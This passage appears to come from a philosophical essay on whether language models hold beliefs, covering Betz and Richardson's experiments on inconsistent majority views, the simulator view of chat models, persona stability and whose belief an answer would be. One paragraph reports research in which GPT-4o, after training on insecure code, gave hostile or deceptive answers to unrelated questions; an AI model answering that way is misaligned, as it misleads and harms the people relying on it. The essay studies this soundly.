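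Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, suspected that language models have the same problem, because they learn how often people assert each sentence. They simulated 120 groups of 5, 15 or 25 authors, each with a consistent ranking of some or all of 200 items. These simulated authors wrote short texts in an artificial language that could express only which of two items ranked higher. Betz and Richardson trained a small model from scratch on each group's texts and measured its beliefs by having it fill in the missing relation between two items.

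They then looked at sets of three sentences that can't all be true. A model was inconsistent if its two lowest degrees of belief in such a set added up to more than 1. In the tennis example, two in three authors support each sentence, so the two lowest add up to 1.33. Some models were inconsistent on as many as one set in five, although no author had contradicted themselves. Models tended to be more inconsistent when the majority views among their authors were more inconsistent, with a correlation of 0.54. Betz and Richardson regard this as strong evidence for their explanation. But the correlation leaves about 70% of the variation between models unexplained, so other causes probably contributed.

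They don't claim to have shown that the same thing happens in models trained on ordinary language, but they mention an older model, XLM-RoBERTa, that placed Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris and Paris north of Warsaw. Post-training may reduce the problem in chat models by favouring one character's answers over an average of many characters' answers.

The tennis example weakens the argument from consistency, and repeated questioning wouldn't reveal the problem. A model that had learned the majority view on each pair of players could give the same three answers every time and endorse each one when it saw it again. Yet no author holds all three views, and they can't all be true, whatever the players' heights. Each answer may reflect what most writers say, as an opinion poll does, so consistency alone doesn't show that the model believes its answers.

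Betz and Richardson also reduced the contradictions by having the models write texts that drew conclusions from their own strongest beliefs, then training them on these texts. In one set of groups, inconsistent cases fell from about 15% to under 4%. Further training on Betz and Richardson's own texts had no comparable effect. They compare the process to a person thinking through their opinions and revising the ones that clash. That may be a fair comparison, but the artificial world in the experiment contained no facts about which item really ranked higher, so the models became more coherent without learning anything about the world.

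### The model as a simulator

Janus, a pseudonymous writer, and Shanahan and colleagues developed the simulator view, which offers another explanation of how a model could be consistent without believing what it says. As Beckmann and Butlin describe it, a base model can produce countless characters, such as a doctor, a Shakespearean villain or a conspiracy theorist. The villain's opinions fit together because incoherent villains are rare in the text the model learned from. On this view, a chat model's steady support for free buses may be evidence only about the character it is playing.

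*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) describes a human case in which Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen in a game of Dungeons and Dragons. The Queen dislikes bards and often says that life was better before they were allowed into court. Another player, Callum, can predict the Queen's remarks quite well. But Roberta need not have any opinion about bards. She wants to keep the game going and enjoy herself, and she has beliefs about how the Queen would behave. The Queen's consistency is good evidence of *those* beliefs.

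Defenders of the assistant character reply that it is much more stable than a role in a game. Beckmann and Butlin cite a study in which three open models played 275 roles. In Gemma 2 27B, four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation in internal activity between the roles, though in Llama 3.3 70B it took 19. In all three models, the main dimension ran from roles close to the usual assistant, such as teacher and librarian, to roles far from it, such as demon and sage.

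A character's attitudes also seem to be connected. In another experiment that Beckmann and Butlin describe, researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave hostile or deceptive answers to half of a set of questions, many of which had nothing to do with code, while versions trained on secure code gave no such answers. If narrow training can change so many answers, the answers must have a shared cause. Davidson would expect the same of beliefs, which form a connected system. But the shared cause could be a style of response that doesn't reflect any view of the world.

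The comparison with Roberta is limited because she has a life outside the game, and her real opinions show when she stops playing. It's not clear that a chat model has any opinions besides the assistant's. When a model does represent something different from what its role expresses, researchers can sometimes find it. Beckmann and Butlin report that when models played historical figures convincingly, their internal representations of truth stayed largely intact, whereas the training that made models broadly hostile changed them more. The first result looks like acting. If researchers looked for another opinion behind the assistant's opinion of free buses and found none, it would make little sense to call the assistant's opinion acting.

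### Whose belief would it be?

If the assistant believes that free buses speed up boarding, the belief could belong to the model, to the assistant as a character, or only to this conversation. A different kind of consistency is relevant to each possibility.

| Whose belief | Agreement that would support it | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's | The same answer in many fresh contexts | The answer varies from one conversation to the next with no new evidence |
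| The character's | The same answer whenever the model acts as this character | The answer stays the same when another character takes over |
| The single conversation's | Agreement within the conversation that copying can't explain | The answer changes within the conversation for no reason |

Beckmann and Butlin report that Chalmers rejects the view that the model is the believer, because its behaviour varies too much between contexts. That may be too sweeping, since Smolin and Wilder found that part of the position they measured carried over from one piece of reasoning to another. The rest did not carry over, as one would expect if beliefs were partly separate between conversations.

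The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that even a single conversation contains a lasting believer. He argues that only the transcript and the unchanged weights connect one step of the calculation to the next, and he calls the impression of a lasting conversation partner the "persisting interlocutor illusion". Beckmann and Butlin reply that the stored calculations connect the steps much more richly. Their "ghost in the machine" experiment supports them, although a model can rebuild those calculations from the transcript and the weights, the two links Birch already accepts.

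Beckmann and Butlin treat the character as a serious candidate for the believer because a conversation can change character partway through. An assistant that gradually comes to describe itself as conscious may end up with different values as well as different opinions. One could say that the same believer has changed its mind. The railway worker Phineas Gage is usually considered to have remained the same person after an iron rod went through his brain, even though he changed so much that people who knew him said he was "no longer Gage". One could also say that a second believer has taken over, but a clean break is hard to defend because the new character still has access to everything the old one wrote and to the stored calculations behind it.

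The writer and the judge are more clearly separate when the model changes during a conversation. Some chat services switch models this way, for example when a question needs longer reasoning. The new model can't use the old one's stored calculations, so it processes the transcript from the beginning and forms its own. If the first model wrote that free buses speed up boarding and the second calls the claim true, the second is agreeing with another model's sentence, even though the transcript labels both messages as the assistant's and the user sees one assistant being consistent.
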